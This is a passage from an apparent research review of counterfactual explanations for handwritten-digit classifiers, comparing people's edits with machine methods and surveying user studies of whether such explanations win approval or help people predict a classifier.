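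The table gives three of the other measures. Confidence is the network's average confidence in the new digit over repeated runs with some of its units randomly switched off. IM1 is the ratio of autoencoder errors, where lower is better. The last column scores a simple classifier that was trained only on the 50 edited images and labels each test digit by its nearest example. A score of 100% would match the 75.57% accuracy achieved with 50 carefully chosen real digits.

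| Source of the edits | Confidence | IM1 | Usefulness as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.62 | 1.01 | 42.72% |
| Dhurandhar and colleagues | 0.59 | 1.00 | 43.17% |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 0.66 | 1.01 | 49.25% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 45.76% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 50.05% |

People's edits came first on all three, though they only narrowly beat the prototype method in the last column. They were also closest to typical examples of the correct digit when Delaney and colleagues compared images by their effect on the network's training. In a pilot with doodles instead of digits, the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, and people added rotor blades. The machine methods that produced an edit made almost invisible changes to a few pixels. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make meaningful changes based on what the new class usually looks like,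 rather than minimal changes to pixels.

The scores are for the pixel-by-pixel average of many people's edits to each image, not for individual edits. If two people each add a stroke of 16 fully inked pixels in different places, each edit has an L2 size of 4, but their average contains both strokes at half strength and has an L2 size of only about 2.8. Averaging therefore understates the L2 size of individual edits, which strengthens the finding that people's edits are larger. Because of the averaging, the IM1 scores also don't measure how realistic any one person's edit was. The editing tool, however, may have increased the measured sizes, because enlarging an image and shrinking it again can alter pixels that nobody edited.

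### Does this count against the smallest edit?

The study shows that people asked to correct a digit change more than they need to. It is weaker evidence that they would prefer a large edit as an explanation.

The participants were correcting images that already showed the right digit. A person can read a badly written 5 as a 5 before any edit, so the editor can't rely on seeing the 5 appear to know when to stop. The tool let participants draw, erase and reset, but not test an edit on the network. Since they couldn't check whether a smaller change would work, drawing a very clear 5 was a sensible precaution.

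The hand edits in Sharif and colleagues' study suggest that seeing the network's answers affects how people edit digits. Their editor could see these answers and needed to change only about 35 pixels on average to mislead both people and the network. One motivated researcher made the edits, so they show what is possible rather than what most people would do. A direct test would be to repeat Delaney and colleagues' experiment with correctly classified digits and show half of the participants the network's answer after every stroke.

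The purpose of the edit also matters. Someone helping a program learn has a reason to draw a typical 5, while someone asking why the program answered 3 wants to know what that answer depended on. In a later version of the paper, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2024) also attribute the gap between people and machines to differences in "explanation goals".

Looking for the smallest edit is still reasonable if the edit must also change the digit that people see. Tramèr and colleagues' successful sparse edits suggest that changing about 25 well-placed pixels is often enough. σ-zero changed the answers of two robust networks with fewer pixels, a median of 9 for one and 16 for the other. A search that stops at 9 pixels will therefore often stop too early to change the digit a person sees, but the extra changes need not be large.

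### What people approve of

Most of the evidence about whether people approve of counterfactual explanations comes from tabular data. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactual explanations on eight scales, including overall satisfaction. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed these ratings, known as CounterEval. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether a person could carry out the change) and trust (whether the rater believed the change would produce the desired outcome).

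More complex explanations were not necessarily less satisfying, and people do not always prefer small changes. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot with 20 people in which the counterfactual they preferred matched the one chosen for closeness to the original in only 63.81% of cases.

The trust scale measures whether people believe an edit would work, so an edit can score well even if the classifier would reject it. Delaney and colleagues describe REVISE's images as well-formed examples of the correct digit, yet the network's average confidence in them was 0.33, the lowest of all the methods. A study that measured only approval could therefore rank REVISE above methods whose edits the network classified with more confidence. Choosing edits by approval favors methods that show people the features they expect, whether or not the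 classifier uses those features.

Supporters of human evaluation can rightly argue that an edit nobody can read explains nothing, however faithful it is. This makes legibility necessary, but not sufficient, for a good explanation. They can also point out that the network gave people's own edits an average confidence of 0.94, so an edit can be both clear to people and accepted by the classifier. This is a weaker argument, because any accurate network should recognise a clearly drawn 5, and high confidence in the finished image does not show which strokes the network used.

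### Whether edits help people predict the classifier

Asking people to predict the classifier's output is a better test of this objection, because an edit that misrepresents the classifier should lead them to predict wrongly. No known study measures whether digit counterfactuals help people make these predictions, and there are no known user studies of digit counterfactuals from 2025 or 2026. Recent user studies have mostly used tabular data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, collected ratings from 167 people but used only tabular explanations.

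The closest evidence from images is inconclusive. Delaney and colleagues review a test by Goyal and colleagues in which 26 people worked with bird photographs. People who saw counterfactual regions were 77.8% accurate and those who saw no explanation were 71.1% accurate, but the difference was not significant at the usual level. In a study of 1,150 people by Cai and others, seeing doodles from the same class improved people's understanding of a doodle classifier, but seeing similar doodles from other classes did not.

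Studies without images show that explanations can improve either approval or prediction without reliably improving the other. Domnich and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Waa and others in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions. Wang and Yin found better predictions without a reliable increase in trust.

A prediction test for digits needs to prevent people from scoring well just by reading the digit. Delaney and colleagues' network was 98.93% accurate, so a participant who ignored the explanations and named every digit correctly would predict almost all of its answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study that avoided this by using a set of images half of which the classifiers got wrong, so a participant who always named the true class would score only 50%. The 107 digits that Delaney and colleagues'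 network misclassified would be enough for a small test like this.

A stronger version would use a classifier with a known weakness, such as relying only on stroke length. One group would see the smallest edits that change the classifier's answer, another would see edits made with a generator, and a third would see none. All three groups would then predict the classifier's answers to new digits, and the first two would also rate the edits they had seen. If the group shown the generator's edits gave higher ratings but made the worst predictions, people would have approved of an explanation that misled them.
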